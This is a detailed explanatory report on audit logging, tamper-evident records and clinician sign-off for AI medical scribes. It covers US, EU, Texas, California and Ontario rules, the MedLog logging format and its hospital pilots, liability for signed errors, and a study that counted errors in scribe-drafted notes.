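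More specific US requirements come from the certification of health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* lists 13 criteria on privacy and security. Three concern auditing: "auditable events and tamper-resistance", "audit reports" and "auditing actions on health information". ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed dropping at least the first two in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the final rule of 26 October 2026 is much narrower. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement. If so,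 the audit criteria survive.

The final rule does remove a different source of information about AI, the 31 "source attributes" that certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users since January 2025. These include who built the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes describe a tool in general, so they could not show which model version drafted a particular note. But an AI event record that gives only a version number is more useful if the hospital can look up what that version is. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, 60 days after publication, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

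*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and help monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. Whether an AI scribe is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and largely on whether EU law treats it as a medical device. These duties start in December 2027 or later.

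Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Clinical AI has no such list, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that developers must derive the log's contents from their risk assessment and the system's purpose.

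*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors does not satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures arise from how people divide up work with the system and oversee it. This correctly describes the ramipril case, where the dose did harm because the draft was wrong and nobody caught it. The paper's reading of the law is less secure. The legislators required the names of the people who verify results only for biometric systems, which suggests that they left this requirement out elsewhere on purpose.

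Two further articles cover who keeps the logs. The Act calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so here the scribe vendor is the provider and the practice is the deployer. *Article 19*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the same of deployers. Limiting the duty to logs under their control could leave a gap if the vendor calls a language model hosted by a third company, because neither the vendor nor the practice may control the most informative log.

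For access logs, EU law is specific. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, a framework for sharing health records across the EU. It requires record systems to include a logging component that records at least five things about each access, or group of accesses:

- the care provider or other individual who accessed the data
- the patient
- the categories of data
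- the date and time
- the origin of the data

The requirements also cover, with suitable adaptations, AI systems whose makers claim they work with health record systems. They apply from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 for test results and discharge reports. With such a log, the practice could establish that the colleague looked at the patient's medicines before renewing the prescription. The five items don't include the note's wording or the model that produced it, so even a fully compliant log might not show where the 5 mg came from.

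### MedLog's nine fields

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a common format for AI event records. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol that computer networks have long used to send event messages to a central log. Each use of a model creates one record with nine fields. The right-hand column below shows these fields for the telephone call, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Contents | Entry for the ramipril note |
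|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifier, times, server, MedLog version | Event E-881 in run R-310, 11 March, 14:11 |
| Model instance | Model and version, with a reference to its documentation | Language model M-7 |
| User identity | The software that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Scribe 4.2, for the doctor |
| Target identity | The patient or other subject of the output | The patient's record number |
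| Inputs | Instructions and data, or pointers to them | Transcript, template, laboratory result, medication list |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved passages, reasoning traces, confidence scores | The entry retrieved from the medication list |
| Outputs | What the model showed to people | Draft with "ramipril 5 mg" |
| Outcomes | Later clinical actions and results, where feasible | Prescription renewed at 5 mg; fall |
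| User feedback | Ratings and comments | None |

Software assembles the record from several messages. The first is sent when the model starts, before it has produced anything, so a record exists even if the model crashes. This message contains a new event identifier and the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages include the same identifier and add the remaining fields as they become available. The message containing the draft would arrive a minute later, and the one recording the fall three weeks later.

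The scribe's speech recognition model and drafting model would each have a MedLog record. A shared run identifier would connect them, so the practice could compare what each model produced.

A log's usefulness depends on how many of the fields a hospital fills in. Noori and colleagues allow sites with little infrastructure to record only the header, model and outputs. Such a record would show that M-7 wrote 5 mg, but not whether it had received an old medication list. They also suggest storing pointers to clinical data instead of copies, which saves space and exposes less patient information. But the pointer has to identify the version of the medication list that the model received, since someone may have corrected the list before the practice investigates.

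Sampling raises a similar problem. To save storage, a hospital may keep detailed traces for only some uses of a model. Tracing one note in ten may be enough to estimate how often a scribe gets doses wrong, but if one of those notes leads to an injury, there is a nine in ten chance that investigators will have no detailed trace of it.

### Four pilots

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four AI systems already running in hospitals.

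| Place | What the AI system did | Length | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

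**San Diego** is the closest of the four to an AI scribe, because a language model there read clinical notes and its answers went into a report. US hospitals must report whether they treated severe sepsis according to a standard called SEP-1. Checking this for one patient takes 63 steps, traditionally done by hand. The hospital's system asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, up to 17 of the questions.

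The paper's summary table lists 60 patients for this pilot, while a figure lists 48. According to the methods section, the system needed the language model for only 48 of the 60. All the records concern those 48 patients, with an average of about 78 records per patient and a median of 63.

Most of this volume comes from repetition. For each question about a section of the notes, the model answered seven times and the system took the majority answer. (3,766 is exactly 7 × 538, so the log apparently contains one record for each of the seven answers.) Seven answers form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers calculated

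agreement = (pairs with the same answer) ÷ 21

If one of seven answers differs from the rest, agreement falls to 71%, because only 15 of the 21 pairs match. Average agreement across all patients and questions was 95.4%, and all the answers matched in 83.6% of cases.

Agreement was lower for questions that required interpretation, such as identifying an infection (86.4%) or severe sepsis (88.4%), than for facts that notes tend to state outright, such as pregnancy (100%) or refusal of treatment (98.9%). The model also identified the documented discharge destination very consistently (98.9%), but when it was asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left, its answers conflicted at least once for 36.6% of patients.

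The 95.4% figure measures agreement between the model's answers, not their accuracy. A model that misunderstands a sentence in the same way seven times scores 100%. If a scribe took the ramipril dose from an old medication list, seven drafts might all contain the same old dose of 5 mg. Low agreement is more informative, because at least some of the conflicting answers must be wrong. A hospital could use it to choose which answers a person should check first. To measure accuracy, the log would also need the correct answers, for example from a nurse who had read the same notes.

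The most important safety finding came from Bern, where the warning system recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes from bedside and laboratory data. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old, but only 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Such a low score would have falsely reassured a doctor. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the model had probably learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk.

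Earlier testing had found only a minor effect of this kind because it left out periods when key measurements were missing. The researchers could see the problem in the log because it recorded the age of each laboratory value as well as the prediction. For a scribe, the equivalent would be the date of the medication list. A log with only the model's output would have shown a falling score in Bern and a dose of 5 mg in the telephone case, with no sign that either came from stale data.

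The Bern log also confirmed a complaint from staff about alarms just after admission. Of all alarms, 16.5% came in the first hour, and the unit stopped sending those to doctors. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves. The researchers acknowledge that a record of the order of events can't show which explanation is right.

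The New York appointment model was a mediocre predictor overall, but a very large log showed that it was badly wrong about evening appointments. It predicted that 31.7% of these patients would not come, and 58.5% did not. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so a smaller sample could easily have missed the problem. The model also performed worse in severe weather.

The system in Ho Chi Minh City created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus exceeded 50%. Such a log can show false alarms, and this one showed that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering. It cannot show which patients got worse without an alert, because the software recorded nothing for them. An equivalent log for an AI scribe would cover only notes in which a doctor had reported an error.

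The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can log AI systems during ordinary care and learn things that testing before release missed. All of these discoveries were patterns across many patients or uses. None of the pilots included an AI scribe or used the log to reconstruct how a particular patient came to harm.

### Detecting changes to a log

After the patient's fall, the vendor, the practice and the doctor all have something to lose, and one of them may control the log. HHS warns that intruders and malicious insiders can alter audit logs to hide what they did. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short number, or fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In the chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it.

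Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has far too many possible fingerprints for anyone to find a second text with the same one. A toy version is enough to show how the chain works. Suppose the software represents the text of each entry as a number and calculates

fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + entry number) ÷ 997

starting from a previous fingerprint of 0. The log of the telephone consultation has three entries:

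| Entry | Entry number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:12, M-7 drafts "ramipril 5 mg" | 512 | 512 | 262 |
| 14:15, doctor opens the draft | 430 | 350 | 576 |
| 14:16, doctor signs "ramipril 5 mg" | 871 | 754 | 781 |

For the second entry, 31 × 512 + 430 = 16,302, which leaves a remainder of 350. For the third, 31 × 350 + 871 = 11,721, which leaves 754.

Now suppose someone at the vendor changes the first entry to "ramipril 2.5 mg", so that the doctor appears to have introduced the error. The new text has the number 262, so anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 262 instead of the stored 512. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the second one is wrong, because it should now be 576 instead of 350. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, ending with 781.

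After that, nobody can detect the forgery from the log alone, because the chain is consistent again. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the forger's control has kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 754. Detecting deletions from the end of the log requires the same copy, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without the third.

The vendor could therefore send the practice its latest fingerprint every hour with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the vendor later presented a log ending in 781, the practice could show that the vendor had signed 754 for the same moment. In this arrangement, called a signed append-only log, the software only adds entries, and outsiders hold signed evidence of what the log contained at each point. The vendor could still change new entries unnoticed for up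 to an hour, until it sends the next fingerprint.

### Blockchain or a signed log?

Some researchers propose a blockchain instead. This is a ledger, usually itself a hash chain, that many computers hold copies of and add entries to only by agreement. Alu and Oluwadare cite a design that stores every audit entry on a blockchain so that nobody can modify or delete it afterwards. They also recognise that public blockchains, which anyone can join, may be too slow and need too much computation for clinical use. For their own framework, which is still only a design, they prefer a "permissioned" blockchain, open only to approved members, with some of the data stored elsewhere.

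The best argument for a blockchain is that no single organisation controls the log. A vendor with a signed log could show one version to the practice and another to a regulator, and the practice and regulator would notice only if they compared fingerprints. A shared ledger makes this comparison as part of its normal operation.

For an AI scribe, this advantage is small. The parties are typically a care provider, a vendor and a model provider, which know each other and have contracts. If the vendor sends its signed fingerprints to the care provider and to one independent body, all three would have to cooperate to rewrite the log unnoticed. A permissioned blockchain with three members would give much the same protection, but it would need more software and a procedure for agreeing on every entry. It might be worth the effort for a record that passes between dozens of hospitals with no custodian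 they all trust.

Permanence is also a drawback when the entries contain health data, because the law sometimes requires deletion. The entries should therefore be kept in ordinary storage, with only their fingerprints in any shared ledger, which then does little more than the signed log.

A hash chain or blockchain will preserve a mistake if the scribe's software records the wrong model version, and it can't reveal an event that the software never logged. For most practices, the more urgent problem is probably that they have no record of AI events at all.

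### Unread pages, unknown versions and watched staff

The log in the example shows that the doctor opened the draft at 14:15 and signed it at 14:16, but not whether the doctor read it. The page may have been open while the doctor was on the telephone or looking at another window. Three seconds on screen would be too short to read a full page, but even ten minutes would not prove that the doctor had read it. Similarly, if the log covers every way of opening the transcript and shows that nobody opened it before the signature, the doctor did not check the dose against it. An entry would show only that the doctor had the opportunity to check.

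The model version is also hard to log reliably. MedLog calls for a stable identifier, but a practice can only record what the vendor discloses. "Scribe 4.2" may be the name of an application whose underlying language model changes several times a year. If the vendor doesn't disclose a change, notes from before and after it carry the same label, and the practice can't identify those that a faulty model drafted. Hospitals can capture some of this information themselves by placing logging software between their systems and the models they call. That doesn't work for a scribe on outside servers, because the vendor calls the model and the hospital receives only the finished draft.

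Vendors also have a reason to resist detailed logs. Noori and colleagues warn that a large collection of inputs, outputs and reasoning traces could help a competitor imitate a model or reconstruct its instructions. A buyer therefore needs a contract that entitles it to the exact model version used for each note and to the complete record after an incident. Such a contract would not cover a doctor who pastes a transcript into a consumer chatbot on a private phone.

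Employers can also use logs of what clinicians do to manage them. From the entries above, an employer could calculate how long each doctor spends on a draft, how many words they change and how often they open the source. Some of this would be useful for safety, for example to find clinics where doctors sign nearly everything within seconds, but employers could equally use it to discipline slow doctors. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but does not prohibit them from using the system's logs to assess staff. HHS advises restricting audit trails to authorised personnel, and Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in the bodies that govern the logs.

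Monitoring of this kind can also make the log less reliable as evidence. Noori and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people start to optimise a measure once others judge them by it. If a practice required drafts to stay open for at least a minute before signature, doctors in a hurry could leave them open for that long without reading more carefully, and the log would still record longer review times.

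## Clinician sign-off: what a signature on an AI draft means

The word "reviewed" can mean any of five acts, and a doctor can perform some of them without the others. Many rules on AI-generated reports use the word, and most people would apply it to the doctor in the invented consultation, who opened the draft at 14:15 and signed it at 14:16.

| Act | What the doctor does in the telephone case | What could prove it |
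|---|---|---|
| Opening | Brings the draft up on the screen | An entry in the access log |
| Reading | Reads every line, including the ankle examination | Nothing directly, though a log can show that there was too little time |
| Verifying | Compares "ramipril 5 mg" with the transcript or recording | A log of which source the doctor opened, which shows only that a comparison was possible |
| Attesting | States "I checked the drug doses against the transcript" | The stored statement, which proves that the doctor made it but not that it is true |
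| Authenticating | Signs the note, which makes it an official entry in the record | The electronic signature, with its time and the version signed |

In practice, a single click on "Sign" often stands for all five. The signature is the easiest of them to prove, but it is little evidence that the dose is right. A correction is better evidence, because a doctor who changed 5 mg to 2.5 mg must have compared the figure with something, even if only with memory. If a signed draft has no corrections, the doctor may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked.

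A doctor who is short of time might sensibly verify every drug dose and skim the rest. An accurate attestation would then be "I compared the drug doses with the transcript" rather than "I have reviewed this note", which would overstate the check. An attestation is therefore most useful if it names the statements checked and the source they were checked against. Ontario's auditor has called for software to force clinicians to attest before they sign, though clinicians can easily start clicking through a forced statement without checking the note.

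### Dictation and the US hospital rule

Long before AI, doctors signed text that someone else had typed. They dictated into a recorder, a typist produced the note hours or days later, and the doctor had to check and sign it. Some busy doctors skipped the check, and their letters went out marked "dictated but not read".

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to ensure that every entry in the medical record is legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated (42 CFR 482.24(c)(1)). The person who authenticates an entry must be the one "responsible for providing or evaluating the service provided".

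In *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told hospital inspectors that the rule requires a method that makes each author take "a specific action" to confirm that an entry is theirs or their responsibility and that it is accurate. This rules out treating silence as approval after a deadline, as well as "auto-authentication", in which a doctor signs an entry they cannot review, for example because the typist has not yet transcribed it. Doctors may not lend their signature codes to colleagues, and the hospital must show how it prevents changes to an entry after signature.

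This guidance does not mention AI. CMS revised several neighbouring items on medical records in its *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) but did not list this one among the changes. An AI draft appears within minutes, so the doctor can review it, and a hospital that requires a click on each note avoids auto-authentication in the strict sense. The doctor's action must also confirm that the entry is accurate, but CMS does not specify what to compare it with, so a doctor who relied on memory would probably comply. Inspectors check signatures, times and security features, and CMS does not ask them to compare a note with what the patient said.

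This gap was small with dictation because the doctor had chosen every word. A typist might mishear "2.5" as "5" but was unlikely to add an ankle examination the doctor had not dictated. Atiku similarly argues that clinical drafts are not new, but that generative software writes fluent, plausible text whose errors may not look like transcription mistakes.

Sign-off on paper was sometimes more detailed than it is in software. When doctors use a preprinted order set, CMS expects them to sign the last page and initial each place where they have added or struck out something. If the order set is a single electronic document, the final signature is enough. An AI scribe could restore the more detailed sign-off by prompting the doctor to confirm each drug dose separately.

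Medicare also has signature rules for payment, which apply outside hospitals too. In *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), CMS tells the contractors who check claims that a scribe does not have to sign. The treating clinician's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". CMS does not say whether "scribe" includes software. If it does, the doctor in the telephone case affirmed a note that recorded an ankle examination that never happened.

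CGS Medicare, one of these contractors, says in its *Top Provider Questions* that it will not accept documents marked "Signed but not read". The rule is understandable, but the easiest way for a doctor to comply is to sign without reading and leave off the mark.

CMS also suggests wording for an attestation to use when a signature is missing or illegible. The clinician declares that the entry reflects "notations that I made" and is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. This wording suits an AI draft poorly, because a clinician who accepted the draft unchanged made no notations. CMS does not require this wording, so a practice could write its own statement that identifies the AI scribe and says the clinician checked the draft.

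### Texas, California and Ontario

Newer rules deal with AI directly. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if they meet certain conditions, including reviewing all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

The bill the Texas Legislature first considered was stricter than the law it enacted. The bill covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and would have made practitioners check the accuracy of the information before entering it in the record. The enacted law omits "or other purposes", the explicit accuracy check and the requirement to check before entry. The review duty therefore probably covers a scribe that proposes a diagnosis or treatment, but may not cover one that only writes up a telephone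 call. Each breach of the law can carry a penalty of up to $5,000 if negligent and $25,000 if deliberate, and three or more breaches can put a practitioner's licence at risk.

Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not cover chart entries. The Medical Board of California (2024) reported that legislators later amended the bill to exempt communications that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The exemption is now subdivision (b) of the California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1339.75*.

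Suppose the scribe also drafts a letter telling the patient to continue ramipril at the wrong dose, 5 mg. The clinic must tell the patient that AI wrote the letter and whom to call if the software sends it automatically, but not if the doctor skims it and then sends it. The exemption makes sense if review makes the text the clinician's own, but it sets no standard for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to be the person who spoke to the patient.

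A second California law, AB 1979, deals with AI that informs care. It received its chapter number on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). An earlier version would have required clinics to ensure that a professional exercised judgement when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on AI output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes how legislators replaced this with a duty on clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the ability to exercise independent judgement. As in Texas, the final text is weaker than the draft, because it protects the opportunity to review but does not require the review. It still places the duty on the organisation, which controls how much time the doctor has. The law exempts documentation that involves no professional judgement. That might cover a plain transcript, but a scribe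 that writes the assessment and plan is harder to exempt.

Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner went further on how software should behave, in guidance on AI scribes published on 28 January 2026 (DWW, *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*). The guidance is for "custodians", the people and organisations that control health information under the province's privacy law. According to Atiku, who quotes the text, custodians should have AI-generated information reviewed for accuracy before it enters the record. The software should also flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone has verified it. The guidance is not a statute, but the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026) treats it as a sign of where regulation is heading.

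In the telephone case, the flag would appear at 14:12, when the model finished the draft. A specialist who requested the record at 14:14 would not receive the note. If the software treated a signature as proof of review, the flag would disappear at 14:16 and the note could go out with the wrong dose. Blocking unsigned text is a useful protection that software can enforce reliably, but it also blocks correct drafts. If a doctor goes home without signing one, a colleague on duty at the weekend can't see it.

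### The "drafting fiction" and a reply to it

Atiku, who analysed 74 official documents, calls this pattern the "drafting fiction". In law, a fiction is something that everyone agrees to treat as true for a practical purpose, such as the idea that a company is a person. Here, the fiction is that a signature turns a provisional draft into a proper record. Atiku considers the convention useful and does not accuse anyone of bad faith, but the documents rarely define the work that is supposed to justify the change of status.

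The purpose of clinician review also varies between documents. An English hospital trust reassures patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". The Ontario commissioner uses review to control what enters the record. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health makes the clinician confirm that the notes are "true, accurate, and complete". Clinicians still have to decide whether to check the draft against memory, the transcript or the audio, how long to spend, and what evidence of the check to keep. Product approval does not remove the need for these decisions, because an AI scribe can pass every procurement test and still get one patient's ramipril dose wrong.

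The evidence for this is decent but limited. Only 13 of the 74 documents are directly about scribes. Atiku coded all 74 alone, and a second pass removed 344 of the 714 original code assignments. The re-check was thorough, and Atiku published a supporting passage for every code that survived, but the number of removals shows how much depended on one person's judgement. The study also excluded professional bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association because they have no regulatory power, yet practical advice on checking a note may well come from bodies like these. The study is therefore better evidence that official documents leave checking undefined than that clinicians have no guidance at all.

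Armitage had already taken a simpler view in *Response to Sun and Colleagues* (2025), a reply to an article on the ethics of AI documentation. Armitage argues that clinicians are as responsible for the AI-generated documents they review, edit and approve as for documents they write themselves. Armitage therefore sees no need for special liability rules or patient notices for AI summaries, or for clinics to keep transcripts, since they never kept transcripts of ordinary visits.

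This is convincing as an account of who is responsible. It gives the patient one identifiable person who must answer for the note, and it prevents doctors from blaming the software for text they approved. Much of it is also compatible with Atiku's analysis, because a clinician can be fully responsible for a note and still have too little time to check it.

The underlying disagreement is over whether approving a text is enough like writing one. Armitage assumes that the draft only summarises its source, so that any bias in it was already there. The ankle examination in the draft is a counterexample, because it appears nowhere in the call. A doctor typing the note would have had to decide to write that sentence, but a doctor reading the draft could approve it without noticing it. Armitage offers no data on how often clinicians notice such things.

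Armitage answers worries about opaque software by pointing out that the clinician can cross-check the summary against its source material, but then argues that clinics need not keep the transcript. These claims are consistent only if the clinician checks the summary before the transcript is deleted. Nobody could then repeat the check if the patient fell three weeks later.

### Objections from clinicians

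In *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) studied how clinicians discuss AI-generated notes, using 484 comments from 120 threads in eight Reddit communities, most of them for doctors and other health workers. They conclude that the signature works as a "legal shock absorber", with the organisation benefiting from the AI scribe and the clinician who signs taking the blame for its errors.

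One commenter argues that any system that rewards productivity above all else discourages proofreading. Another has found that doctors who are particular about their notes spend about as long correcting a draft as writing one from scratch. A third leaves most assessments and plans as the AI wrote them.

Others describe errors that make signing a draft riskier than it looks. In one case, an AI scribe recorded that the doctor had given the patient a specific percentage chance of responding to treatment, but the transcript showed that the patient had been speculating. If the doctor had signed the draft, the record would have contained a prediction under their name that they never made.

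These comments can't show how common such problems are. The writers are pseudonymous, some are patients or software developers, and the researchers found the threads by searching for terms such as "ai scribe" and "correct the note". One commenter had never come across a hallucination, only mix-ups over who said what and between similar-sounding terms. Atiku and Olakotan go too far when they conclude that working conditions make human oversight impossible. The doctor who caught the invented percentage did so by checking the transcript, which is what oversight is supposed to achieve. The comments better support the narrower point that careful checking uses up much of the time the scribe was meant to save.

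### Who is liable for a signed error

If the patient with the broken wrist sues, the doctor who signed the note is an obvious defendant. Professional regulators leave doctors little room to shift the responsibility. The Medical Council of New Zealand, for example, holds that a doctor's registration "cannot be transferred" to an AI system.

The practice may be liable too. Atiku cites an English testing centre's summary of the national position, under which the organisation that deploys a scribe or the individual user is liable if the scribe doesn't meet the required standards. NHS England also warns of possible liability where the duty of care is non-delegable, meaning that an organisation cannot fulfil it by giving the task to someone else.

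Vendors' responsibility is much less settled. Contracts often determine how much money a practice can recover from a vendor. The Ontario commissioner advises caution if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care is usually one. Custodians who choose a vendor from a pre-approved list still have to do their own checks. NHS England considers software that generates summaries likely to be a medical device, and under medical device law the manufacturer has its own safety duties, whatever the doctor signs.

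These rules do not set out how a court should divide the damages, which could depend on how the error arose. If the language model wrote 5 mg when the transcript had 2.5 mg, the practice has a stronger complaint against the vendor, but the doctor also missed an error that checking the transcript would have exposed. If the dose came from an old medication list the practice had failed to update, the vendor has a better defence. The doctor's signature is the same in both cases, so the parties would need the provenance record and the AI event record to establish where the error came from.

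### Trainees, absent signers and bulk signing

**A supervisor may have to countersign a trainee's note.** CMS leaves this requirement to state law and hospital policy. Where either requires a countersignature, the hospital's medical staff rules must set out the process. With an AI scribe, the software writes the note, the trainee who saw the patient corrects it, and the supervisor countersigns. The second signature may add little protection if the trainee expects the supervisor to catch mistakes and the supervisor assumes the trainee has compared the doses with the transcript. It would help to have the trainee attest to checking the note against the source and the supervisor attest to the diagnosis and plan.

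**The signer was not present.** If a doctor goes on leave before signing an order, such as a prescription or test request, US hospitals may let a colleague sign it unless state law forbids this. The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) made permanent a rule that lets another practitioner responsible for the patient authenticate an order. According to *A 0454* (2013), the CMS guidance on that rule, the colleague must know the patient's condition and care plan, and takes responsibility for the order being "complete, accurate and final".

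The stricter wording, about the person who provided or evaluated the service, applies to notes. Medicare's payment reviewers also expect colleagues in the same group not to sign record entries for each other. This makes sense because a colleague can judge an order, which concerns what should happen next, but did not hear the conversation that a note describes. A colleague who signed the ramipril note could check it only against the transcript or recording. If the practice still had either, that check might catch the wrong dose more reliably than the first doctor's memory would.

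**Bulk signing.** At the end of a clinic, a doctor selects 20 drafts and signs them all with one click. This is largely acceptable if the doctor read each draft earlier in the day. CMS expects the doctor to confirm that each entry is accurate, and it is hard to see how one click could do that for 20 unread drafts. Still, this is not quite the auto-authentication that CMS describes, because the doctor could have opened every draft and chose not to. If the log covers every way of viewing a draft and shows no views for 14 of the 20, the doctor signed those 14 unread. Software could refuse to sign any draft that the doctor has not opened, but it could not ensure that the doctor reads the drafts after opening them.

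### Imaging reports that no clinician signs

Some AI-generated reports have no signer. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classes them as normal. Nobody reads or verifies such a report before it is final, so no clinician attests to it.

An AI report that no clinician has seen fits poorly with the North American rules. The US hospital rule requires a responsible person to authenticate each entry. A head of radiology who signed a nightly batch of unseen reports would supply a name, but the practice would come close to the automatic authentication that CMS rejects. California's AB 1979 bars clinics from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Interpreting an X-ray is probably one of these functions, and the exemption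 for documentation would not apply because interpretation involves professional judgement. If a hospital applied Ontario's guidance on scribes to these reports, the software would hold them back indefinitely because nobody would clear the flag.

Armitage's principle doesn't settle responsibility here either, because it depends on a clinician having approved the document. Responsibility would have to rest with the manufacturer and with the hospital that chose to use the software. A patient whose tumour the software missed could not argue that a radiologist should have seen it, so the dispute and the evidence would concern whether the hospital had good reason to accept the software's rate of missed disease, and whether it kept checking that rate once the software was in use.

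## Whether clinician review catches the errors

Sign-off protects patients only if clinicians find the errors in a draft before they sign it. Researchers have counted the errors in AI scribes' drafts fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about how many of those errors clinicians catch. Most of the evidence on clinicians' review comes from simulations or from drafts of patient messages.

### A census of three scribes

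The most detailed count comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and audited the resulting 565 notes. One scribe wrote two versions of each note. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 were written by the researchers.

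An AI model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one known type of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. These went to a panel of two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Each read the full transcript and note and was told to reject the alleged error if it could justify doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed. After this review, 618 findings remained, about one in ten of those sent to the panel.

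At least one of these findings appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no patient record, and they sometimes invented a name, sex or calendar date that a hospital system might have filled in. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. The 618 findings include repeats, because several passes could report the same mistake, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors.

Many of the errors resemble those in the invented telephone call. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another case, the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg, half the maximum single dose. Cetraben, a skin cream, was recorded as cetirizine, an allergy tablet. On the researchers' written scale, 476 of 617 graded findings were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety,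 though earlier steps had already filtered out many minor faults.

Two clinicians then checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Both samples also included alleged errors that the panel had rejected, 13 in total, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine, so together they dismissed only one of 46 alleged errors. Fox and colleagues concede that their design can't show whether nearly all of the errors were real or clinicians tend to accept whatever software flags.

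Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, and the team did the study there without outside funding. Composo could gain customers if readers conclude that scribes need more testing, but it makes none of the three scribes, and the team published its prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts. The team did not publish the notes or name the products, so outsiders can't recheck the figures for each scribe.

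The study didn't compare scribes' drafts with notes that doctors wrote themselves, so it can't show whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors do. It also counted errors in drafts, not in signed notes.

### Strict and lenient counting

The count depends heavily on what the reviewer accepts as an error. To measure this, Fox and colleagues had the same model, Claude Opus 5, rejudge 1,295 alleged errors in 115 of the notes, using the same transcripts but a more lenient instruction. Under the original strict instruction, the model was to reject an alleged error if it had a defensible reason to or was uncertain. Under the lenient one, it was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the fault was minor or arguable.

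| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

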